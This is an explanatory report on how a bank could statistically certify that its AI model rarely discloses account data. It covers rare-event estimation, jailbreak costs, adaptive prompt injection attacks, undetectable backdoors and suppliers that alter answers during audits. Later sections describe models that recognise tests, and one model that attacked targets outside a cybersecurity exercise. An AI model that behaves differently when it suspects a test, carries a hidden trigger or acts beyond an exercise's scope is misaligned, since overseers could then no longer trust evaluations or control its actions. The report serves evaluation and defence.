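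∫ (from p to r) of (t − p)(t + c)^(−α) dt,

where a small positive c keeps the error finite when the estimate is zero. The value of α controls how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. With c = 0 and α = 2, the formula reduces to Wu and Hilton's.

Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. At α = 1.5, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, staged sampling had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models. On the two-layer model, it tied with the method that recombines activations. At α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more, the recombination method did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A bank deciding whether to release an assistant would probably also prefer overestimates to underestimates.

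Staged sampling can also work through an ordinary commercial interface, without access to a model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often models write extremely long replies. They turned random numbers into prompts of 40 tokens and sent 1,000 of them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. They kept the 100 prompts with the longest replies, generated 900 more by varying them, and repeated this twice. In the final group, 33.5% of replies reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was

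0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries. The same number of random prompts would have produced only about one such reply on average.

In four comparisons on open models, the average of five staged estimates fell within the 95% interval from random sampling. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. The estimates apply only to artificial prompts, which the researchers built with the help of a second model. Changing that model sometimes changed the estimate by a factor of about 100. For Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts.

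The bank would have the most trouble finding a score that rises gradually, as reply length does, because its rule check returns only yes or no. It could have a judge rate how close each reply comes to a disclosure, for example by whether it confirms that the caller has an account. This would help if the assistant tends to give hints before it gives figures. If the assistant refuses politely until someone mentions a will and then reads out the balance, the ratings could not guide the early stages of the search.

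### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict the riskiest prompts in a much larger deployment. They start from each prompt's violation probability, q(x), which can be measured even when a single reply would almost certainly be clean. They convert it into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln q(x)),

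which rises as the violation probability rises. They then assume that for high scores, the share S of prompts scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S = aψ + b.

This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three forms, and the straight line corresponds to the one called the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

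Suppose the bank tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest 1 in 100 have a violation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and the straight line implies that it will keep shrinking to two thirds of its previous size with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should then have a violation probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. The riskiest of the bank's 10 million monthly conversations would have a probability of about 16%, although the test would almost certainly have produced no disclosures.

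To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tested two Claude models and the base models behind them. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

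The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The line depends on only ten prompts, so one unusual prompt can change it considerably. A small test also may not reach the part of the distribution where the line holds.

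The forecast also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Even if they do, it can miss a fault that is unrelated to the other risky prompts. If one phrase in a million makes the assistant recite every balance, and no other prompt can cause a violation, then 1,000 test prompts will probably all have a violation probability of zero, which leaves the forecast no trend to extrapolate.

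Most of the experiments approximated q(x) by the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which can miss replies that give the same information in different words. Angell and colleagues instead used their importance-sampling estimates, which cover any reply the judge considers harmful. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But the forecast covered only about 2.3 times as many prompts as it was based on, and different wordings of the same request could appear in both groups.

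### How far each method has reached

Some rates in this table concern replies to one prompt and others a whole distribution of inputs, so a smaller number does not always mean a stronger result.

| Method | What it gives | Smallest rate reached | Access needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up reply probabilities | Proven upper and lower bounds for each prompt | Threshold of 10% | Token probabilities | Replies are short, at temperature 1 |
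| Guided search for harmful replies | Proven lower bound for one prompt | 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴ | Weights | Later text cannot undo a violation |
| Proof plus sampling | Proven bound at a stated confidence | 10⁻⁹, by calculation only | Source code | The input distribution is known |
| Importance sampling of inputs | Estimate | About 10⁻⁹, on tiny models | Weights | The search can find triggering inputs |
| Importance sampling from a steered copy | Estimate for one prompt | About 10⁻⁴, checked by brute force | Weights | The copy produces the same kinds of violation |
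| Staged sampling of activations | Estimate | About 10⁻⁹, on tiny models | Weights | The fitted distribution matches real activations |
| Staged sampling of prompts | Estimate | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | Ordinary queries | Rising scores lead towards violations |
| Forecasting from the riskiest prompts | Estimate | Riskiest prompt in 90,000, from 900 tested | Token probabilities | The tail follows a straight line, and deployment resembles the test |

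## When an adversary chooses the inputs

A violation rate of at most 1 in 1,000 is an average-case guarantee. It limits the chance of a violation when someone draws an input at random from a particular distribution. The bank needs a worst-case guarantee, which would cover every input, because an attacker can type anything and needs only one message that works.

Suppose the bank's assistant has passed its check with 2,995 clean conversations. Its only fault is that it reads out the balance to anyone who claims to be a dead customer's executor. Such claims come up in 1 in 10,000 conversations in the test distribution, so the violation rate is 0.01%, a tenth of the tolerance. The assistant deserved to pass, but the result may not hold for users who make such claims more often.

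For a customer whose conversations resemble the test distribution, the guarantee means that the chance of a disclosure in any one conversation is 1 in 10,000.

A clerk at a law firm that settles estates writes to the bank only about dead customers' accounts. The clerk means no harm, but every conversation ends in a disclosure. The test probably included no such conversations, since 2,995 random draws have a 74% chance of missing them all. Kaur makes the general point that harm can be confined to inputs that almost never occur in testing but almost always occur in use. Without an assumption about how the test and deployment distributions are related, a clean test result therefore puts no upper limit on harm in deployment.

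An attacker who doesn't know about the fault has to search blindly. If each try succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p tries on average. For the attacker, p is higher than the overall rate of 1 in 10,000, because the attacker is always an unverified caller and only 1 conversation in 20 involves an unverified caller. Among unverified callers, 1 in 500 claims to be an executor, so an attacker who imitates unverified callers at random needs an average of 500 conversations. At five minutes each, that takes about 42 hours. If the assistant's violation rate were exactly at the bank's tolerance, the attacker would need an average of only 50 conversations.

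Lowering the violation rate and limiting how often one person can try both slow this kind of search, but neither does much against directed search. An attacker who correctly guesses that bereavement confuses the assistant needs only one conversation, and can then repeat the trick on other accounts or sell it.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

The cost of finding a successful attack is often more informative than a violation rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates this cost for four leading models. FAR.AI looked for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would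 cost more than $14,000. It stresses that this does not certify the models as safe. The estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

Defences that do well on fixed lists of attacks can also fail when attackers adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that were among the strongest on a static benchmark. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a public competition in which 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 leading models produced more than 60,000 policy violations.

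### Faults that are rare in testing but common in use

The example of the law firm's clerk shows that a fault can matter a great deal without an attacker. Srivastava has a theorem on how wrong an estimate of deployment risk can be in such cases. It applies to passive evaluators, who draw test inputs at random and don't use earlier replies to choose them.

Imagine two assistants. One is safe, and the other misbehaves on certain trigger inputs but is identical to the first on everything else. Triggers make up a share ε of test inputs and a share d of inputs in use. L is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two assistants' deployment risks therefore differ by dL. The argument has three steps:

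1. With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, a test of n inputs contains no triggers.
2. In that case both assistants give the same replies, so the evaluator has to report the same estimate for both.
3. The two true risks are dL apart, so the estimate's errors for the two assistants add up to at least dL, and average at least dL/2.

For at least one of the assistants, the expected error is therefore at least (dL/2)(1 − ε)ⁿ. Srivastava's Theorem 4.1 gives half of this,

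(dL/4)(1 − ε)ⁿ,

because the proof counts no error at all when the estimate is on the correct side of the midpoint between the two risks.

Suppose law firms start using the bank's assistant, and executors' conversations rise from 1 in 10,000 to 5% of traffic. The faulty assistant discloses data in all of these conversations and the safe one in none, so L is 1. After 2,995 queries, (1 − ε)ⁿ is 0.741, and Srivastava's formula gives an error of at least 0.93 percentage points, about nine times the tolerance. The sharper version raises this lower bound to 1.85 points. If the evaluator knows that the risk is either 0 or 5%, the best strategy is to report 2.1% after a clean run. The average error is then 2.1 points for either assistant. Reporting zero after a clean run would be correct for the safe assistant but 5 points too low for the faulty one.

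The theorem is correct, but its assumptions limit where it applies:

- **The evaluator has no deployment data.** A bank with logs can sample from them. Once 5% of traffic comes from executors, 59 logged conversations will include at least one of theirs 95% of the time. The danger is greatest before release and just after the mix of users changes. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that is tested on few snowy roads and then driven only in a snowy region.
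- **The evaluator is passive.** A tester who thinks of asking about estates will find this fault immediately. Srivastava's separate bound for adaptive testers scatters the triggers at random, which makes their expected share the same in testing and in use. A large gap between the two therefore requires either a topic that testers overlooked or someone who knows where the triggers are.
- **The faulty assistant behaves perfectly on other inputs.** An assistant that trusts executors too readily might also trust people who claim to have power of attorney, which would give testers more chances to notice. Srivastava offers an extension for partial leakage, but it still assumes identical behaviour on all inputs that aren't triggers.

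Srivastava also acknowledges that these are worst-case constructions, and that the bounds don't imply that typical models have such triggers.

### Looking for triggers inside the model

Srivastava proposes examining the model's internals with a probe, a classifier that flags inputs when it detects that the model has entered its trigger state. If the probe's sensitivity s and specificity c are known, the share of flagged inputs can be converted into an estimate of the share of triggers, using the same correction as for a machine judge. According to Theorem 8.3, estimating the deployment risk to within e, with failure probability δ, takes

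18 ln(12/δ) / ((s + c − 1)²e²)

samples from the deployment distribution and as many again from the test distribution. With a probe that is 90% accurate on both triggers and other inputs, estimating the risk to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million of each.

This remedy requires deployment samples, and the problem arose because the bank has none. If it had them, it could run the assistant on them and score the replies. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, about 18,400 conversations would then give the same precision, assuming the rule check is accurate. For this remedy, the bank would also need to know how accurate the probe is. Measuring that requires examples of the trigger state, which nobody has for an undiscovered fault.

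Part of the theorem is also wrong. To estimate the loss on trigger inputs, Srivastava combines the average losses on flagged and unflagged inputs. Suppose the probe raises no false alarms but misses half the triggers. Every flagged input is then a real trigger, so the average loss on flagged inputs is already correct, but the formula doubles it. If triggers always cause a violation, the estimated loss is 200%. A correct formula would have to account for the number of inputs in each group.

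### Hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find

A dishonest developer could also plant a fault, known as a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on a random sample of applications. But the company could keep a secret key that lets it change the model's decision on any application by altering the application slightly.

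The researchers prove that a company could build such behaviour into any classifier so that a tester who can only query the model has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from an honest model. This holds for any efficient test, meaning one whose running time doesn't grow too steeply with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that digital signatures of the kind used in online security can't be forged.

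For some simple learning methods, the paper proves a stronger result: even a tester with the model's weights and training data can't efficiently tell whether the model has a backdoor. The result covers random Fourier features and a type of network with one hidden layer, but not the training of today's language models. It relies on other cryptographic assumptions, which are widely believed but unproved. Neither result implies that such behaviour arises by accident.

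The bank's statistical guarantee still holds for a model with this kind of backdoor, because altered applications almost never appear in a random sample. Certifying that small changes to an input won't alter the decision is much harder. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a model can be indistinguishable from a perfectly robust one even though every input can be changed slightly to reverse the decision. They discuss having the company prove instead that it followed an agreed training procedure, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training.

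In Srivastava's Theorem 7.3, the secret is held by whoever supplies the inputs in deployment, rather than by the developer. Under a similar cryptographic assumption, a model can misbehave on every input in deployment while an efficient tester who can only query it does almost no better than chance at telling whether it is safe. Srivastava notes that the result fails if the tester can independently compute the function that the model uses to recognise triggers. A tester with access to the weights might be able to do that.

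### Testing with attack traffic

The most direct way to account for attackers is to include their messages in the test distribution. The bank should make a separate claim about attacks, since an average over all traffic can hide a weakness in a small part of it. If 149 independent attacks all fail, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of attacks drawn from the same source would succeed.

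If each attack is a whole campaign that costs $100 to run, a success rate below 2% means an attacker of this kind would spend more than $5,000 on average for one success. The bank can compare this with what the account data is worth to a criminal. An attacker with a better method might spend much less.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an automated attacker, which adapted over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail was a filter in ordinary program code that checked replies before they reached the user. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks on it.

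If the 15,000 attacks had been independent, the rule of three would put the filter's failure rate below 0.02%. But the attacker learned from earlier rounds, so they amount to far fewer independent trials. They also all came from one automated system, and a person might think of something it never tried. NIST recommends adaptive evaluations because red-teaming can reveal new weaknesses even after developers have dealt with the known ones. The bank would therefore have to keep updating its attack traffic, and each result would apply only to the kinds of attacker included.

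### Limiting how far the inputs can shift

If the bank can't sample from future traffic, it could try to limit how much that traffic will differ from the test distribution. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs. Srivastava points out that if this distance is at most τ, the two risks differ by at most τL. For the bank, the violation rate in use is therefore at most the rate in testing plus τ.

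This bound is too loose to help much with rare violations. When executors' conversations rise from 0.01% to 5% of traffic, the distance is at least 4.99 percentage points, so a tested limit of 0.1% becomes about 5.1%. To guarantee a rate below 0.2%, the bank would have to know that no group of conversations, however defined, would change its share of traffic by more than 0.1 percentage points. The share of questions about tax forms probably changes by more than that every spring.

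The bank could instead limit how many times more common any conversation becomes. If none becomes more than twice as common, the violation rate can at most double. Testing at a tolerance of 0.05%, which takes 5,990 clean queries, would then keep the rate below 0.1%. This works for small changes in all kinds of traffic, but executors' conversations became 500 times more common. An attacker can cause a billion-fold change by always sending a message that had a one-in-a-billion probability under the test distribution.

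Both limits are also hard to verify. Almost every conversation is unique, so the bank can't estimate the probability of each one from its logs. It can compare the shares of broad categories, such as topics, and repeat the check when a share doubles, but this would miss changes within a category. Kaur's measurements of text similarity can't be used in either formula, because they don't measure probabilities. Distribution-free testers don't help either, because they need samples from the new traffic.

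### Self-correction

For some functions, a checker can turn an average-case guarantee into one that covers every input. Suppose a program f is supposed to compute a linear function g but gives wrong answers on some inputs. An attacker who knows which inputs are wrong will choose one of those. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong (2026), in *Lecture 12*, describe how to recover the correct answer for any input x, as long as f is right on at least 7/8 of inputs:

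1. Pick a random y, and query f on y and on x − y.
2. Add the two answers.
3. Repeat with new values of y, and return the most common total.

Since g is linear, g(y) + g(x − y) = g(x), so the total is correct whenever both answers are. Whatever x the attacker chooses, y and x − y are each equally likely to be any input. Each answer is therefore wrong at most 1/8 of the time, and the total at most 1/4 of the time. Repeating the procedure makes a wrong final answer as unlikely as the user wants.

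For example, let the inputs be the whole numbers from 0 to 100, with arithmetic that wraps around after 100 as a clock does after 12. The correct function is g(x) = 3x, but the program returns 0 instead of 60 when x is 20. If y is 7, the procedure queries the program on 7 and 13, gets 21 and 39, and adds them to get 60. If y is 50, it queries 50 and 71, since 20 − 50 wraps around to 71, and gets 49 and 11, which also add up to 60. Only two of the 101 possible values of y, 0 and 20, make the procedure query the faulty input.

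If f is wrong on at most 1 input in 1,000, each total is wrong at most 1 time in 500. The chance of a wrong final answer then falls quickly:

| Repetitions | Queries | Chance of a wrong answer, for any input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 500 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 83,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 7 | 14 | 1 in 1.8 billion |

Without self-correction, an attacker who knew a faulty input would get a wrong answer every time.

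The linearity test can establish that f is accurate enough. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong state that if the test fails in fewer than 2/9 of rounds, f differs from some linear function on at most that share of inputs. This guarantee does not hold at 2/9, since one function fails the test in 2/9 of rounds but agrees with the closest linear function on only a third of inputs. The checker must also know that the linear function close to f is the intended one, and f must not change its answers in response to earlier queries.

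### Applying self-correction to trained models

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to neutralise backdoors without finding them. The proof holds however well the developer has hidden the backdoor, because it depends on the structure of the correct answers and not on the model.

Suppose an applicant's features are all numbers and the correct credit score is close to a linear function of them. Subtracting one application from another could give an invalid application, such as one with a negative income. The researchers therefore query two random applications that lie on a straight line with the one in question, and extrapolate from their scores to predict its score. They choose the two so that each, taken alone, is uniformly random. They repeat this several times and take the median prediction.

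The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of features, but the procedure magnifies small errors. With 20 features, keeping the corrected score within 10 points of the intended one requires a model accurate to within 0.025 points on most applications. The theorem also assumes that applications are spread evenly over the range of possible features, but real applications aren't spread evenly.

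For models with yes-or-no features, the same researchers use the Goldreich-Levin algorithm to find the large Fourier coefficients, then re-estimate them from trusted data. This works for simple decision rules, but only if the model is already very accurate. If the correct decisions follow a tree of at most five yes-or-no questions, the guarantee requires an error rate below about 1 in 37,000.

The bank's assistant doesn't have this kind of structure. Rewording a caller's message many times and taking the majority decision on whether to disclose can't replace self-correction, because every rewording of "I am the executor" still comes from an executor, so the majority would be wrong too. Goldwasser and colleagues raise the same objection to randomised smoothing, which combines a model's answers to slightly altered versions of an input. They point out that an attacker can corrupt the model's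 answers to all the nearby inputs. Self-correction avoids this by querying inputs from all over the domain.

That is possible only if answers to random inputs determine the answer to the input in question. A checker can't use the assistant's replies to randomly chosen callers to calculate whether to disclose data to a different caller. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that if the correct answers have no structure, querying an existing model is no more useful, up to a constant factor, than collecting new labelled examples. In that case, neither gives any information about inputs the checker hasn't seen.

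A refusal always complies with the disclosure rule. The login program in front of the account database can therefore enforce part of the rule on every input, including an attacker's, without working out what the assistant should have said.

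## When the tested system behaves differently under test

Every query count so far assumes that the checker sees the same behaviour as customers. But the supplier of the bank's assistant could alter the assistant's answers during a check, serve customers a cheaper model, or update the model afterwards. The model might also detect a test and behave more carefully. In all these cases, the arithmetic would still be correct, but the result would apply to a system that customers don't use.

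### Altered answers

Companies can often tell which queries come from an auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the terms Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scams. Meta repeatedly ran the same searches itself to delete the scam ads before the regulators found them.

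The bank's supplier could do something similar. An assistant with a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 should produce about three disclosures in 2,995 test conversations. A supplier that recognises the test only has to replace those replies with refusals.

Most research on this problem concerns group fairness, where an auditor compares approval rates between groups. One defence is to record the company's answers and forbid it from contradicting them later. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a company that passes the audit with one model and can then switch to any other model that gives the same answers to the audit's questions.

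If the auditor knows that the model is simple, a few answers can determine all the others. Suppose a model approves everyone above some income, and there are a million possible incomes. Binary search finds the threshold in 20 queries, and the company then can't change any decision without contradicting an earlier answer or using a different kind of model. But a high-capacity model can fit any set of decisions, so the auditor learns nothing about the decision for one applicant from the decision for another. Godinot and colleagues prove that, for such models, no way of choosing queries gives a better guarantee than random sampling, even if the auditor reads each answer before choosing the next query.

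Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness the company can add after such an audit. Suppose a model decides on 10,000 loan applicants, 5,000 from each of two groups, and approves half of each group. To favour the first group, the company could approve its 2,500 rejected applicants and reject the second group's 2,500 approved ones. That makes N = 5,000 decisions it would like to change. If the auditor records B answers and the larger group has s members, the company can still widen the gap in approval rates by at least

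(N − B) / s.

With 10,000 applicants and 1,000 well-chosen queries, the gap could still grow from 0 to 80 percentage points. With a million applicants and the same 1,000 queries, the gap could reach 99.8 points. The audit therefore needs more queries as the number of applicants grows, which is not the case when the company is honest.

The formula gives a worst case because it assumes the company can deploy a model with any pattern of decisions. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, Verma and colleagues found smaller gaps than the formula gives. Larger audits reduced the gaps further but did not eliminate them.

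### What the auditor knows in advance

An auditor who knows roughly what honest answers look like may be able to spot altered ones. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor with a labelled dataset, such as loan applications with known correct decisions. If the company's answers differ too much from the labels, the auditor concludes that the company has altered its answers.

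This defence fails if the company knows the dataset, because it can then choose answers that are fair and close enough to the labels. If the dataset is private, the company has to guess. Its best strategy is to equalise approval rates while changing as few answers as possible, but this may still take it past the auditor's limit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues derive a detection probability that rises from 0 to 1 as the distance between the labels and the nearest fair set of answers approaches the limit. Their formula assumes that every model within the limit is equally likely, which an auditor would struggle to confirm.

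Correct answers don't help the bank in the same way. When an unverified caller asks for a balance, the correct reply is a refusal, which is also what a dishonest supplier would substitute for the assistant's real reply. To detect the substitution, the bank needs to know what the assistant really tells customers.

### Hidden verification queries

One way to find out is to ask some questions through the ordinary customer channel and then hide the same questions in the official test. These are verification queries. If the company alters m of the n answers in the test, the 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues gives the chance that k verification queries reveal it as

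1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ,

where q is the probability that the company fails to recognise a verification query. If the company alters 5% of its answers, 60 verification queries catch it 95.4% of the time when q is 1, and 91.4% of the time when q is 0.8.

But a company may need to alter far fewer than 5% of its answers. In an audit of 400 applicants, half from each group, changing two answers can hide a gap of one percentage point. Even with q = 1, 60 verification queries would catch this only 26% of the time. They would catch the bank's supplier, which alters three replies in 2,995, only 6% of the time. Catching the supplier 95% of the time would take about 3,000 verification queries, as many as the check itself uses. If the bank can collect 3,000 replies as an ordinary customer without the supplier noticing, it should score those and skip the official test.

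The formula also assumes that the assistant always gives the same answer to the same question. Its replies are partly random, so two replies to one question could differ without any interference from the supplier.

Godinot and colleagues also propose hiding which answers the auditor will use. The company first answers a long list of questions and commits to its answers. The auditor then reads a random selection using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides the selection from the company. To pass reliably, the company has to alter answers across the whole list.

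Suppose the auditor reads 400 answers from a list of 2,000, with equal groups and a generous tolerance. By the paper's formula, a company that wants to hide a one-point gap and pass 95% of the time would alter 220 answers. With five verification queries and q = 0.8, the chance of detection rises from 2% to 37%. However, the theorem proves only that 220 changes are enough, and the company may need fewer. If approval rates are near 50%, a normal approximation suggests that about 84 would be enough, which would make the chance of detection 16%.

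This method takes the auditor little time, since reading one entry from a one-gigabyte database takes about 0.12 seconds. The main expense is the company's longer list of answers. The method would give the bank less protection, because a supplier can recognise disclosures without knowing which replies the bank will read. Screening 100,000 conversations with a machine judge at 5 cents each would cost the supplier $5,000, compared with $150 for the original 2,995.

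### A different model behind the same name

Many companies reach language models through a gateway, a service that passes requests to models from several developers. The gateway could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. If it diverted 30% of the bank's conversations to a model that disclosed data in 1% of those it handled, this would add 0.3 percentage points to the violation rate, three times the bank's tolerance.

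Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present IRIS, a test for such substitution that uses only the text of the replies. It asks the model for random numbers or strings. Language models are bad at producing these, and each has its own biases. A classifier learns the biases from known models and then looks for replies that are unusual for the advertised one. If the gateway diverts a share d of requests, and the substitute gives an unusual reply with probability t, the number of queries needed to see at least one with probability 1 − δ is

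ln(1/δ) / (d × t).

This is the bank's usual formula with d × t in place of the tolerance. For d = 10% and t = 90%, it gives 34 queries at 95% confidence. The formula works only if the advertised model almost never gives such replies. When the two models are hard to tell apart, the number of queries grows as 1/d² instead.

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 commercial and open models. For typical pairs of models, about 64 queries were enough to distinguish honest service from service that diverted 5% of requests, 32 for 10%, 16 for 20% and 8 for 40%. "Enough" here means that a diverted batch looked more suspicious than an honest one 95% of the time, which is a weaker standard than detecting 95% of diversions at a fixed false-alarm rate. In a stricter test with 80 queries and 30% of requests diverted, IRIS detected the diversion 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. That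 result covers 218 of the 272 pairs and excludes those that were too similar, such as closely related models from the same developer.

Eighty short requests cost very little, so the bank could repeat this test every day. But a pass shows only that the bank is probably getting the advertised model. IRIS is designed to ignore changes in temperature, although these can affect how often a model breaks a rule. A dishonest gateway could send requests for random numbers to the advertised model and customers' messages to the cheaper one. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which a weaker model passed identity checks of this kind after fine-tuning.

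Differences can also arise without dishonesty. When Zhang and colleagues compared providers that offered the same open model, they could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart, because providers compress and run models differently. The bank should therefore test the assistant through the provider that serves its customers, not on another copy.

### Updates after the check

An honest supplier may still update the assistant after the bank has checked it. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask which updates preserve a property an auditor has already measured, such as the gap in approval rates between two groups. The company tells the auditor which models it might switch to. The auditor estimates the gap from the old model's answers and looks for candidates with nearly the same gap.

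The number of answers required depends on how varied the candidates are. To find one suitable model among F candidates, the auditor needs on the order of

(18/ε²) × ln(8F/δ)

answers, where ε is the allowed error in the gap. For an error of five percentage points at 95% confidence, this gives about 86,000 answers for 1,000 candidates and 136,000 for a million. Identifying every suitable candidate is harder.

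If there are infinitely many candidates, Ajarra and Basu replace the logarithm with the SP dimension, which measures how many different ways the candidates can treat the two groups. For example, classifiers that draw a straight line through a plane can label three points in eight ways, but only five of these count as different treatment of the groups. If the SP dimension is infinite, no finite number of answers is enough.

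The experiments replaced a logistic regression model with neural networks or random forests, using a limited set of candidates. With 1,000 answers, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on criminal justice data and 0.8 on student data.

Two models with the same gap can reject different people. Similarly, an update could leave the assistant's violation rate unchanged but shift its disclosures from people who claim to be executors to people who claim power of attorney. The bank's supplier also can't list every model it might train next. Repeating the check after each update is simpler and costs as little as $745, but the bank has to know that an update has happened.

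### Models that recognise tests

Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. At a high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment.

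Anthropic has reported a similar trend. Claude Mythos Preview produced about 30% more remarks about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and changes in their wording.

These remarks are an imperfect measure of whether a model behaves differently under test, because it can mention a test without changing its behaviour, or change without saying so. OpenAI warns that reasoning about oversight may not stay visible in what the model writes.

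A model that suspects a test could also behave worse than it would in real use. In some simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute could not tell how much this affected Astra's actions.

Larger samples do not correct this kind of error. Suppose the assistant discloses data in 0.2% of real conversations, twice the bank's tolerance, but recognises 90% of tests and never discloses anything in those. If it recognises risky and harmless tests equally often, its violation rate under test is 0.02%. It would pass the bank's check, which requires 2,995 conversations without a violation, 55% of the time. With 300,000 test conversations, the bank would get a 95% interval of roughly 0.015% to 0.025%, which is a precise estimate of the rate under test but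 excludes the true rate of 0.2% in use.

If the bank knew that the assistant recognised half of all tests, it could halve its tolerance and run 5,990 queries instead of 2,995. But nobody knows the real share, and the share of tests in which the assistant writes that it is being tested can't replace it. The assistant may also recognise the most important tests most often, since an elaborate attempt to extract a balance looks more like a test than a question about opening hours does.

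A better remedy is to make test conversations look like real ones. If the model receives nothing that distinguishes a test from real use, its behaviour can't depend on the difference, so the violation rate is the same in both.

OpenAI came close to this with 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation fixed and had Astra generate a new final turn, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these runs, far less than in Apollo's tests. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76%.

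OpenAI also asked a model to pick the real run from pairs of original and simulated ones. The model chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This implies a total variation distance of at least seven percentage points between simulated and original runs. Some of that distance may come from differences between Astra and the models that produced the original traffic, rather than from flaws in the simulation. But a distance that large cannot rule out a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the violation rate.

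The bank could use the same method with its logged conversations, keeping everything up to the customer's last message and generating only the next reply. This tests one reply at a time in a realistic setting, but it misses faults that build up over several new replies.

### Sampling after release

Singh (2026) argues in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that, in general, a certificate nobody revisits cannot limit what a system does later. After release, however, the bank can draw a random sample of past conversations between real customers and whichever model actually served them. The assistant cannot recognise these conversations as tests, because the bank selects them only afterwards. If it behaves well because it suspects that someone might read any conversation, customers benefit too.

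The bank should keep its own record of each conversation as it happens, so that the supplier can't edit the logs. It also needs a lawful way to let reviewers read customers' messages.

Of the bank's 10 million monthly conversations, about 500,000 involve unverified callers. If people read a random sample of 149 of these and find no disclosures, the bank can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of that month's unverified callers received account data. This holds even if the supplier changed the model halfway through the month, because the claim covers only conversations the bank could have sampled.

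Over a year, the bank makes twelve such claims. To keep the overall failure probability at 5%, a Bonferroni correction gives

n ≥ ln(12/0.05) / −ln(1 − 0.02),

or 272 clean conversations a month. At $5 each, that costs $1,360 a month, or $16,320 a year. An assistant with half the permitted violation rate would fail this check in 93% of months. If the bank wants to accept such an assistant, it should run its larger check every month instead, at $7,850 a time. Alternatively, it could use e-processes to check the results after every conversation.

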